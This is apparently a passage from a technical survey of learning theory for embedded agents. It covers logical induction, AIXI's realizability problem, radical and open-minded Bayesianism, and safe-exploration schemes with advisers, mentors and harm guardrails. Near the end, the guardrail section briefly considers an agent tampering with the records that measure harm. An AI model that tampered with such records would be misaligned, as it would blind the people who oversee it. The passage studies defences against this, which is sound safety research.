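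For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and the proof appears on day 20. A trader who buys one share a day could be down by 9.5 on day 19. On day 20 each of its shares becomes worth 1, which puts it 10 ahead. It gains another 0.5 every day after that, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem-prover proves that at least one of two sentences is true but never proves either one. If their prices are 0.2 and 0.3, ten shares of each cost 5 in total and are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

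Every hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has to forecast every observation, but a trader can specialise in one small regularity, such as two prices that should add up to 1, and ignore everything else. This suits an embedded agent, which can represent many small regularities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, presents the criterion as a partial solution to the problem.

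### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It works through a list of all the efficiently computable traders, adding one more each day. On day n it does the following:

1. It makes a copy of each trader for every possible budget b (1, 2, 3 and so on), and scales down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than b in any plausible world.
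2. It combines all the orders into one, giving the copy of the k-th trader with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b).
3. It searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^−n in any world.

Such prices exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices. Consider an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader makes no trades, except perhaps buying at 1 or selling at 0, which can't make a profit.

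For instance, suppose there are two traders and one sentence with price p. The first trader has three-quarters of the weight and buys 0.8 − p shares. The second has a quarter of the weight and buys 0.2 − p shares, where a negative number means a sale. At a price of 0.65, the first buys 0.15 shares and the second sells 0.45, so their weighted orders cancel.

The combined trader's gains therefore add up to less than 1 over all days. Its members' weighted losses add up to at most 2, so if any member won without limit, the combined trader would too. This means no trader can exploit the market. The same argument shows that the k-th trader with budget b can win less than 3 × 2^(k+b), which is 6,144 for the tenth trader with a budget of 1. As in the dominance inequality, the limit depends only on the trader's weight.

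### A distant digit of π

Suppose the sentence for day n says that the decimal digit of π at position Ack(n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. In a common version of this function, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is about 2^(2^(2^65536)). The sentences are easy to write down, but nobody could compute the digit that the fourth one describes.

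A logical inductor's price for the n-th sentence on day n must approach 0.1. If the price were 0.05 or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one such day, wait until the theorem-prover settled the digit, and then buy again on the next such day. About one share in ten would pay 1, so after 1,000 purchases the trader would have spent at most 50 and received about 100. Its winnings would grow without limit, while its risk would stay bounded because it never held more than one unsettled share. The same argument works for any other gap below 0.1, and if the price were too high, a trader could profit by selling shares. In the full proof, the size of the trader's orders varies continuously with the price, growing as the price moves away from 0.1.

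The argument assumes that the digits look random to the traders, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. This is plausible for π, but nobody has proved it.

The price of 0.1 is right only relative to the class of traders. Each digit either is a 7 or is not, so a trader with enough computing power to work out the digits could make a lot of money. Once the theorem-prover determines whether a digit is a 7, the price of the sentence about that digit goes to 0 or 1.

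### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other properties in the same way, by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed. Some of these properties guarantee that the beliefs track the truth, while others guarantee only that the traders cannot exploit the beliefs.

| Subject | Guarantee | Does it reach the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | Every price converges, to 1 for provable sentences and to 0 for disprovable ones | Yes, if a proof or disproof exists |
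| Patterns of theorems | If an efficient program lists theorems, the price of the n-th one on day n approaches 1 | Yes, often long before the proof |
| Apparently random sentences | The price approaches the frequency of true sentences | Only relative to the traders |
| Calibration | If the price is often near 0.8, about 80% of those sentences are true, provided this share converges | For frequencies, not for single sentences |
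| The reasoner's own prices | Its beliefs about its current prices become accurate | Yes, to within a shrinking margin |
| Undecidable sentences | The price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 | No |

Prices must converge, because if a price kept swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy low, sell high, and gain at least 0.2 per share on every swing. The learner with two hypotheses about a fair coin fails this standard. Its posterior weight on the 0.7 hypothesis never stops swinging, so anyone who could trade shares in that hypothesis at that weight would make unlimited profits.

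The result about patterns of theorems applies to long computations. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows, and there is no general proof that it never outputs anything else. A logical inductor still learns to expect one of these three outputs for input n by day n, long before anyone could run the program on that input. Its prices for the three outputs also come to add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

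Calibration needs its proviso because a reasoner with reasonable prices can still look badly calibrated most of the time. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that one unpredictable digit of π per block determines whether its sentences are all true or all false. The right price for each sentence is 0.5. But just after a true block of 1,000, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true. The share of true sentences keeps swinging instead of settling at 0.5.

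The reasoner can also price sentences about itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 0.8". Traders buy this sentence when its price is below 0.8, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise. The price converges to 0.8 and gets so close that traders can't tell whether it is below 0.8. Continuous orders therefore prevent a contradiction here, as random answers do for a reflective oracle. A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs, in that its price for a sentence today comes to match the price it expects to give that sentence in future.

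For undecidable sentences, the argument uses a trader with a total budget of 1. If the price kept falling towards 0, the trader could buy one share for 0.5, another for 0.25, another for 0.125, and so on. It would then hold an unlimited number of shares, all worth 1 in some plausible world. If arithmetic is consistent, the sentence "Arithmetic is consistent" is undecidable. A logical inductor becomes confident that no contradiction will turn up within any number of steps that a program can name, but never certain that none exists. This gap is unavoidable because no computable method can have consistent beliefs in the limit and also become certain of every true generalisation about numbers after seeing all its instances.

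The same open-mindedness lets a logical inductor learn from observations. If some sentences describe bits from the outside world, its limiting prices for them are at least a fixed fraction of the Solomonoff prior's probabilities. These limiting prices therefore have a best-in-class guarantee against every computable predictor, but no program can finish computing them.

### Choosing by promised rewards

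A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't make decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a related standard for choice. Roughly, a rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose predictions of high rewards come true.

For example, suppose that every day an agent can take either 0.4 or a ticket that pays 1 if some distant digit of π is even. Two hypotheses recommend the ticket, one with an estimated payoff of 0.9 and the other with an estimate of 0.5. After 100 tests of the first hypothesis, the tickets have paid about 50 in total instead of the estimated 90, so the agent stops following it. The second hypothesis's estimate is accurate on average and higher than 0.4, so the agent follows it and takes the ticket, having learned the ticket's average value without learning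 to predict any of the digits.

The tests need not take up many rounds. An agent that tests a hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on tests it infinitely often, but only 14 times in the first 10,000 rounds.

This requirement would help the agent that never pulled a lever because it gave the lever a 5% chance of working. The agent would have to test the hypothesis that pulling the lever gives a reward of 1. But if a hypothesis predicted a high reward for driving down a staircase, the agent would have to keep testing that too. The criterion therefore seems as dangerous as asymptotic optimality wherever a test can do permanent harm.

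Oesterheld and colleagues also apply the theory to games, where other players may predict the agent. They prove a folk theorem, which describes the strategies that such agents can converge to. Folk theorems usually allow any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that would include steady cooperation, because it earns each player 3, while a player can guarantee itself only 1 by defecting.

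### How long the guarantees take

The logical induction criterion concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. A reasoner that set every price to 0 for the first million days could still meet the criterion.

No program can calculate how long to wait for good prices either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than 1, so it would eventually be below one of these levels after the calculated day. Searching for such a price and for a proof at the same time would then reveal whether a given sentence was provable, which no program can do for every sentence of arithmetic.

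The algorithm also finds each day's prices by brute-force search, and its inventors call its running time "abysmal". They intend it as an ideal to learn from, like Solomonoff's method. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs.

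In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, an online discussion, a critic argues that the criterion itself is too weak. On any given day, the algorithm has included only finitely many traders. If it stopped adding traders after some enormous number, it would lose its guarantees, but its prices would not change within anyone's lifetime. The critic compares this with solving an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order. That method converges, but unlike Newton's method, it provides almost no information in a reasonable time.

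A defender replies that how fast Bayesian learners converge also depends on the prior weight they give the truth, and that no learner can tell two models apart before their predictions differ. Listing simple traders first would also make the early prices more useful. The defender points out that the construction limits how much each trader can win, much as regret bounds do in online learning.

That limit is real, but it can be enormous. For the hundredth trader with a budget of 1, it is about 8 × 10^30. It also doesn't restrict when the winnings arrive. The trader in the π example has to wait for each digit before buying again, so its profits could take an extremely long time to correct the price, although a cleverer trader might be faster. The critic seems to be right that the criterion alone guarantees nothing useful in a human lifetime. The defender's best point is that the algorithm has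 properties the criterion does not require, and researchers might be able to strengthen those.

Researchers have since also tried to extend the approach beyond a fixed logic. *market logic i* sketches a market in which the goods can be anything with a price between 0 and 1, not just sentences, but leaves parts of the definition unfinished. Demski draws on logical induction to argue for changing beliefs without Bayes' rule.

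### A trader's losses and an agent's

A trader can exploit the market only if its possible losses are bounded. The reasoner on the other side may lose to many traders before its prices improve. This is acceptable if the only harm is some bad prices, but an agent that acts on those prices may lose far more.

Suppose an agent has to decide on day 50 whether to start a machine controlled by a complicated program. The agent gains 1 if the program works correctly and loses 1,000 if it doesn't. Starting the machine has an expected value of about +0.5 if the price of "the program works correctly" is 0.9995, but about −4 if the price is 0.995. A trader who noticed that the price should be 0.995 rather than 0.9995 would expect to gain less than 0.005 per share. The criterion does not guarantee that anyone will have corrected such a small error by day 50, and correcting it on day 51 would not help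 if the loss is permanent.

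## The case that bounded loss is not enough, from 2018

In *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared online in 2018, Demski and Garrabrant start by conceding that the dominance inequality still holds when the truth is outside a Bayesian's hypothesis class. AIXI's forecasts therefore lose at most a fixed amount more than those of any computable predictor, whatever produces the observations. For this reason, they don't accept that AIXI has to assume the world is computable. They suggest it instead assumes that every rival method of prediction is computable.

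The guarantee covers only predictive loss. Without realizability, they warn, five other things may go wrong:

- The posterior may never settle.
- The agent's probabilities may not match observed frequencies.
- The agent may misjudge a mean or another statistic by any amount.
- The agent may be wrong about latent variables, which are quantities that a hypothesis uses but nobody observes.
- The agent may get causes wrong.

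The learner with two false hypotheses about a fair coin suffers from the first two. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* discusses the same kind of case and presents it as an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference.

Demski and Garrabrant also looked for guarantees about AIXI's actions and found two, both of which assume realizability. If the world was actually drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward, but this follows almost directly from AIXI's definition. The other guarantee is that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. They say nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability. So they argue only that a guarantee is missing, which is weaker than proving that such agents fail.

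### Means, hidden quantities and causes

Suppose a robot has watched other machines take a shortcut and is estimating the average cost of a trip. It has two hypotheses, both false.

| | Cost 0 | Cost 20 | Cost 1,000,000 | Mean cost | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.0010 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 9 | 0.0050 |

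Hypothesis A assigns a probability of 0.001 to an enormous cost that never occurs. This adds only about 0.001 nats to its loss per trip but raises its predicted mean cost by 1,000. Hypothesis B gets the mean almost right but has five times A's divergence from the true distribution, so after 10,000 trips the robot is practically certain of A. If the shortcut saves 50, the robot refuses it because it expects to lose 960 on a trip that would gain 40 on average.

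Replacing the million with a billion would make the mean wrong by a million without adding any log loss, so the error can be arbitrarily large. The agent that underrated a rare disaster made the same kind of mistake in the other direction.

The problem is milder for quantities with a limited range. The error in a mean is at most the range times √(KL divergence/2), so for costs between 0 and 1,000, a divergence of 0.001 allows an error of at most about 22. But the best-in-class guarantee ensures only that the learner will do about as well as its best hypothesis, which may itself be far from the truth.

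With latent variables, an agent can make perfect forecasts and still decide badly. Suppose an alarm sounds in a factory on 10% of days, at random. Under all of a robot's hypotheses, the alarm sounds exactly when a machine overheats, and the hypotheses differ only in how often that happens. The robot settles on 10% and predicts the alarm as well as anyone could. In fact, the machine overheats on 1% of days and the other alarms are false. The robot responds to each alarm by flooding the machine with coolant, which saves the machine if it is overheating but cracks it otherwise. The robot expects to save the machine every time, but it cracks the machine nine times out of ten.

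Adding the true account to the class would only partly solve the problem. Bayes' rule doesn't change the relative weights of two hypotheses that make the same forecasts, so those weights would stay at their prior values until the robot tried the coolant. The robot would at least know beforehand that trying it might do damage.

Causes raise a similar difficulty. Another robot observes a lamp and a door every morning. The lamp is on half the time and the door is unlocked half the time. On 90% of mornings, either the lamp is on and the door is unlocked, or the lamp is off and the door is locked, because a guard usually sets both. All the robot's hypotheses make the door depend on the lamp, and the best of them gives every combination the right probability. When the robot wants to get in, it switches on the lamp and expects the door to be unlocked 90% of the time. The door is unlocked only half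 the time, because the lamp has no effect on it.

On each such try, the robot loses an average of 0.51 nats more than someone who forecasts 0.5. If its class included a hypothesis with the guard, at a weight of one in a million, that hypothesis would typically reach even odds after about 27 tries. A wrong belief about causes therefore does little lasting harm if failed tries matter little and the class includes the right cause. But if every hypothesis in the class makes the same mistake, the robot's regret stays low however often it finds the door locked.

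### Is an agent smaller than its world?

Demski and Garrabrant expect the true hypothesis to be missing because an agent is part of its environment and therefore smaller than it. Critics have objected that this doesn't follow, because a part can have a longer description than the whole. For example, a program of a few lines can print every whole number in turn, and most of those numbers take far more space to write down than the program does.

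A model of the world also does not need a second full copy of the agent. Some programs print their own complete source code, so a program can contain a description of itself. The model can also represent the agent with a different program that always behaves the same way. The agent may then have an exact model of the world without at first recognising itself in it.

This objection succeeds if size means length. Demski and Garrabrant partly anticipated it when they noted that an agent could know the true physics but not its consequences. Their argument is stronger if it starts from the limits on an agent's computation. Suppose an agent does a millionth of all the computation in its world. Without shortcuts, it would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to calculate one second of that world exactly. Shortcuts exist for some things, such as the orbits of planets, but not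 for every program. An agent that tried to learn its own decision by simulating itself would have to simulate that simulation too, and would never finish. Reflective oracles avoid this regress only by assuming unlimited computation.

Most of the argument needs only the remaining premise, that an embedded agent usually has no hypothesis that gives the true probabilities before the agent needs them. A Bayesian updates a hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observation, so it needs to know that probability. Demski and Garrabrant compare a hypothesis with unknown consequences to a weight that nobody knows where to put on a pair of scales. The agent can include an approximation among its hypotheses instead, but then the best-in-class guarantee compares the agent with false approximations, and all five failures are possible again.

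An agent in this position is still better off than one with the wrong physics. It may know which approximations are more accurate and be able to improve its forecasts by computing for longer.

Demski and Garrabrant accept ideals that no machine can run, so their objection to AIXI goes beyond the usual gap between an ideal and its implementation. They object that AIXI succeeds by updating over a class that contains the truth, while an agent inside the world faces problems of a different kind. It has to use high-level models, such as models of tables and chairs, that may contradict its more detailed ones. It has to think of possibilities it had not foreseen. It also learns by calculating, and Bayes' rule handles this badly. They report that if an agent starts with an ordinary prior over mathematical statements and updates on each new proof, its beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable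 estimates.

### Radical probabilism

Bayes' rule applies when an agent becomes certain of something to which it had already given a probability. People also change their minds after a blurred glimpse that they could not put into words, or after an hour of thought. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for the glimpse. If it changes the probability of A, then for any other statement B

new P(B) = P(B given A) × new P(A) + P(B given not A) × new P(not A).

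For example, a driver thinks there is a 30% chance of ice on the road. The chance of an accident is 20% with ice and 2% without, so it is 7.4% overall. A glint on the road raises the probability of ice to 80%, and the rule raises the probability of an accident to 16.4%. The driver never becomes certain of anything and needs no hypothesis about how often icy roads glint in just that way.

Jeffrey's wider position, radical probabilism, is that rational beliefs need not rest on anything learned for certain. According to *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023), he traced the idea to Ramsey and de Finetti. Demski took up radical probabilism in his 2020 dialogue and used logical induction as a model of it, because a logical inductor's prices change when it calculates as well as when it observes.

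This freedom would help the learner whose hypotheses are 0.3 and 0.7. After noticing that its 70% forecasts come true only half the time, it could start forecasting 0.5. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because the learner's weights on the two hypotheses are far from equal at that point.

The standard argument against such changes is another Dutch book. Before any flips, the learner will pay 0.58 for a ticket on the second flip being a 1, refunded if the first flip is a 0. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the learner will price the second flip at 0.5 whatever the first flip is. The bookmaker sells the ticket at 0.58 and, if the first flip is a 1, buys it back at 0.5, gaining 0.08. The bookmaker also pays 0.04 at the start for a bet that returns 0.08 if the first flip is a 0, and so gains 0.04 in total whether the first flip is a 0 or a 1.

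This works only because the bookmaker can foresee the change. An agent that foresaw it too could protect itself by pricing bets on the second flip at 0.5 from the start. The argument therefore supports a weaker requirement than Bayes' rule, that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the agent expects to have tomorrow. An agent meets this requirement if it changes its mind in ways nobody could have predicted.

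The weaker requirement does little to determine what an agent should believe. Jeffrey's rule does not explain why the glint should raise the probability of ice to 80% rather than 50%. An agent that forecasts 0.7 for a fair coin and never updates also meets the requirement. Something else has to move beliefs towards the facts. In logical induction the traders do this, but only in the long run.

There may not be a truth for the beliefs to track. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* points out that radical probabilism has no absolute notion of truth if the forecasters never learn the outcomes for sure. Two forecasters can then both count as successful and still disagree permanently. The paper's proof that they must come to agree strongly about the future relies on the assumption that they agree in a weaker sense. A logical inductor is less exposed to this problem, because proofs eventually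 settle many of its sentences.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

An agent could instead keep Bayes' rule for ordinary evidence and add a second rule for new hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, call this open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector tests a restaurant's dishes for Salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it does not. All five dishes she tests are positive.

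If she started with equal weights, the odds are now 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless. But five positives in a row had a probability of only 0.00032 even for a careless kitchen, and she wonders whether contaminated test strips are making every test positive. A standard Bayesian can't consider this idea, because a hypothesis missing from the original list has a weight of zero forever.

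Wenmackers and Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis, which means "none of the above" and yields no predictions. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent moves some of the catch-all's prior weight to it. The odds among the old hypotheses stay the same. The agent then works out how well the new hypothesis would have predicted the data so far. If the inspector gives the contaminated-strips hypothesis a prior weight of 1%, its posterior weight is about 98%, so she doesn't need to order more dishes.

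Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, show how an open-minded Bayesian agent can fail to converge to the truth even when the true hypothesis is on its list. This can happen only if new hypotheses never stop arriving, but whoever proposes them cannot know that the true one is already on the list.

The failure is easy to see in the version with no reserve of prior weight, where the agent can give new hypotheses any weight it likes. Suppose a coin comes up 1 with probability 0.9 and the agent has already found the true hypothesis. Occasionally, someone proposes that the next flip will certainly be a 0, and the agent gives this hypothesis 20% weight. Each time, its forecast probability of a 0 rises from about 0.10 to about 0.28.

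Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that limiting the total prior weight that newcomers can share is not enough. Suppose the coin is fair, the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.5, and the catch-all has the rest. The first newcomer takes half of the catch-all's weight, the second takes half of what remains, and so on, so the tenth gets a prior weight of only 1 in 2,048. But its inventor has seen the data and built it to fit every flip so far with probability 1. If 13 flips have passed since the ninth newcomer arrived, the older hypotheses gave those flips a probability of roughly 1 in 8,192. The tenth newcomer therefore starts with odds of at least 4 to 1 against all the others combined. If it forecasts 0.9 for a 1 on the next flip, the agent's forecast is at least 0.82.

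Each new hypothesis has half the prior weight of the one before, so the trick can be repeated forever by waiting one flip longer each time. The agent never converges, even though the true hypothesis keeps its prior weight of 0.5.

This does not contradict the dominance inequality, which applies to a mixture that contained all the hypotheses from the start. Such a mixture would have used the newcomers to predict the early flips better. The open-minded agent made its early forecasts without them but later gave them credit for those flips.

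The repair removes this credit by giving each newcomer the agent's own record on the past data, so a newcomer's weight on arrival equals the share of prior weight it received. In the example, the tenth newcomer enters with about 0.05% of the weight and moves the forecast by 0.0002. Sterkenburg and de Heide borrowed the idea from prediction with expert advice, where it is used to handle experts who sit out some rounds.

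The dominance inequality then holds again for a growing list. If a hypothesis receives prior weight p when it arrives, the agent's total log loss from then on exceeds that hypothesis's by at most ln(1/p), whatever arrives later. For the fair coin, this bound is 0.693 nats. If the hypothesis is true, the agent's forecasts of the next flip converge to the true probabilities. In the thesis version of the paper, de Heide leaves open whether the agent's beliefs about the whole future also converge.

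The repair loses some of the original appeal because the inspector can no longer count the five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips. If the new hypothesis starts at 1%, each further positive test multiplies its odds against a careless kitchen by 5, so she has to order three more dishes before it becomes the more likely explanation. She could give it a larger starting share, but her reserve is too limited to do that for every new idea. People disagree about whether she should count the old tests. They are good evidence if the hypothesis is natural, but anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits old data perfectly.

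Sterkenburg and de Heide deal only with how to admit a hypothesis someone else has proposed. They leave open when an agent should look for a new one, but suggest that a formal test might detect a misfit between the data and the current list of hypotheses. Such a test would help the robot at the door, which expects to get in 90% of the time but gets in only half the time. The robot in the factory would pass the test until it first used the coolant, because its forecasts of the alarm are already perfect.

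## Learning where mistakes cannot be undone, from 2019

The factory robot could learn that coolant cracks a healthy machine only by cracking one. Someone who already knew how to handle the alarm could have shown it what to do. Before its first move, no agent can tell by itself which action leads to heaven and which to hell, and an agent that keeps trying every action will eventually destroy itself if that is possible. Several researchers have therefore studied agents that can ask for help and learn from what the helper does. These agents can learn about a disaster without causing it, but their guarantees still assume that some part of the truth is on a list of hypotheses the agent already has.

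### Delegating to an adviser

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can hand any decision to an adviser. The adviser's action changes the world just as the agent's own action would, and the agent sees the action and its result. The world has finitely many states. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves.

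The adviser must be "sane", which means two things:

- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- In every state, the adviser takes the best long-run action with a probability of more than some fixed ε.

A sane adviser can still perform poorly. If there are ten safe levers and one gives more reward than the rest, an adviser who pulls levers at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated would get no more reward than the adviser, so the agent also has to learn to act for itself.

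The agent uses Thompson sampling and draws a new hypothesis after a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on its list. If so, the action is safe under all of them, because a sane adviser takes only safe actions. Otherwise the agent delegates to the adviser. It also drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, so that it doesn't keep delegating forever because of very improbable dangers.

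In the heaven-and-hell example, the adviser takes only the action that leads to heaven, whichever hypothesis is true. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates to the adviser. Seeing what the adviser does once lets the agent rule out one of the hypotheses, which is enough to avoid the trap.

The agent rarely has to delegate because each time it does, the adviser's choice provides, on average, at least some minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true. With N equally likely hypotheses, there are only ln N nats to learn. Kosoy bounds policy regret, which includes everything the agent loses by falling into a trap. With a discount factor γ, the average regret per step is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4). The value of (1 − γ)^(1/4) is 0.1 if the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead and 0.01 if it looks 100 million steps ahead. The bound on the number of delegations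 is about ten times higher at the longer horizon.

The constant is large and grows slightly faster than N^1.5. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, ε is 0.1, and a mistake that doesn't lead to a trap loses about one step's reward. Even if the theorem's unspecified numerical factor were 1, an agent would have to look more than 50 million steps ahead for the bound to be below the maximum possible regret.

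Realizability here means that the robot's list of hypotheses contains the true combination of world and adviser. Suppose a bridge is too weak for the robot and the adviser never crosses it, but under every hypothesis on the list the bridge is sound and the adviser sometimes crosses it. The bridge passes the check, so the robot crosses without asking. An adviser who occasionally crossed weak bridges would be just as dangerous, because the robot treats anything the adviser might do as safe.

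### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a much larger list, which can include every computable world. Its agent selects models, most probable first, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. Infra-Bayesian agents plan similarly for the worst case, but over credal sets.

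Such an agent avoids anything new, so it needs a mentor who takes over the decision when asked and shows it what is worth doing. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who only watched for danger might not recognise a harmful plan, even one too complicated for the mentor to have carried out by accident.

To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the mentor's value is 0.7 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, the agent defers 15% of the time. It always defers if its own worst-case value is zero.

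Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause such an event for the first time. Either the mentor causes it or it never happens. The probability that the agent breaks this rule is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true model and c depends on the event.

The proof uses an altered model that is identical to the true one until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors use the same trick, but here it makes the agent safer. Until the event happens, the two models make the same forecasts, so the altered model's weight stays at c times the true model's. The true model's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior value. With a high enough β, the altered model therefore probably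 stays among the plausible ones, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else, or defers if every action is worth zero.

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. The mentor can lower the required β by acting alone at first. If that raises the true model's weight to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it, as long as their class of models is rich enough to include the altered one. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions, but the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever repaired a certain kind of fault, a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't be the first to do so. When a new event is unavoidable, such as the start of a new year, the agent defers. The true rewards are always above some positive minimum,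 so the next reward refutes the altered model and the agent can carry on.

In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor picks each with probability 1/2, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter don't prove a limit on how long any of this takes. They also compare the two policies from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap can meet the standard, as it can with asymptotic optimality.

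These results assume that the agent's classes contain the true world and the mentor's policy. The earlier example of a rare disaster shows what can go wrong when the true world is missing from them. Model 2 gave disaster the right probability, 1%, but model 1 fitted the other outcomes better. After 1,000 observations, model 2 typically has a weight of around 10^−84. An agent with a β of 0.9999999 would ignore it, plan with model 1 alone, and act. Pessimism over plausible models doesn't help if the data have made the model with the right probability of disaster implausible.

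### Bounding the chance of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same property of the posterior to build a guardrail, a check that blocks an agent's proposed action if it might be too likely to cause harm. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

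Suppose α is 0.005 and there are four theories about an action.

| Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Does the guardrail keep the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.009 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | No |

The estimate is 30%, while the average over the whole posterior is 0.6%. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the action if it used the estimate and allow it if it used the average.

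If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step, so its estimate is never below the true probability of harm. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. In the table, this rule also gives 30%. Its guarantee holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give the amount.

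They tested both rules in a game with ten actions, each with an unknown average reward. The agent preferred actions with high expected rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee required an α below 0.00005. With α that close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the posterior, and sometimes it led to both more explosions and lower rewards.

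The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. One theory might predict actual harm and another recorded harm, and the data can't distinguish them while the records are accurate. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the records first fail. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After the records fail, the data would favour the theory about recorded harm.

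In this proposal, realizability is the assumption that the true theory has positive prior weight. If that assumption fails, the posterior normally favours the closest theories in KL divergence, and the estimate includes only the harm those theories predict. In the disaster example, the estimate would be 0.01% instead of the true 1%. Bengio and colleagues list deriving bounds from partial theories as an open problem. Such bounds would not need one correct model of everything.

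### Keeping the total risk small

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use a prior over worlds. They object that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the truth, or an approximation to it, and a posterior that can feasibly be computed. Assuming a finite list of worlds makes the computation feasible, but they think this assumption is often unrealistic.

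In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it, given that none has happened before. The objective is the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 10,000 rounds has an almost perfect average payoff, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

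Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Low regret usually means that as the planned number of rounds, T, grows, the average loss per round goes to zero, but here the total loss must go to zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies what the mentor would do for a similar input, its payoff is lower than the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some fixed L.

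This isn't enough by itself. The paper proves that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. The proof divides the inputs, numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others.

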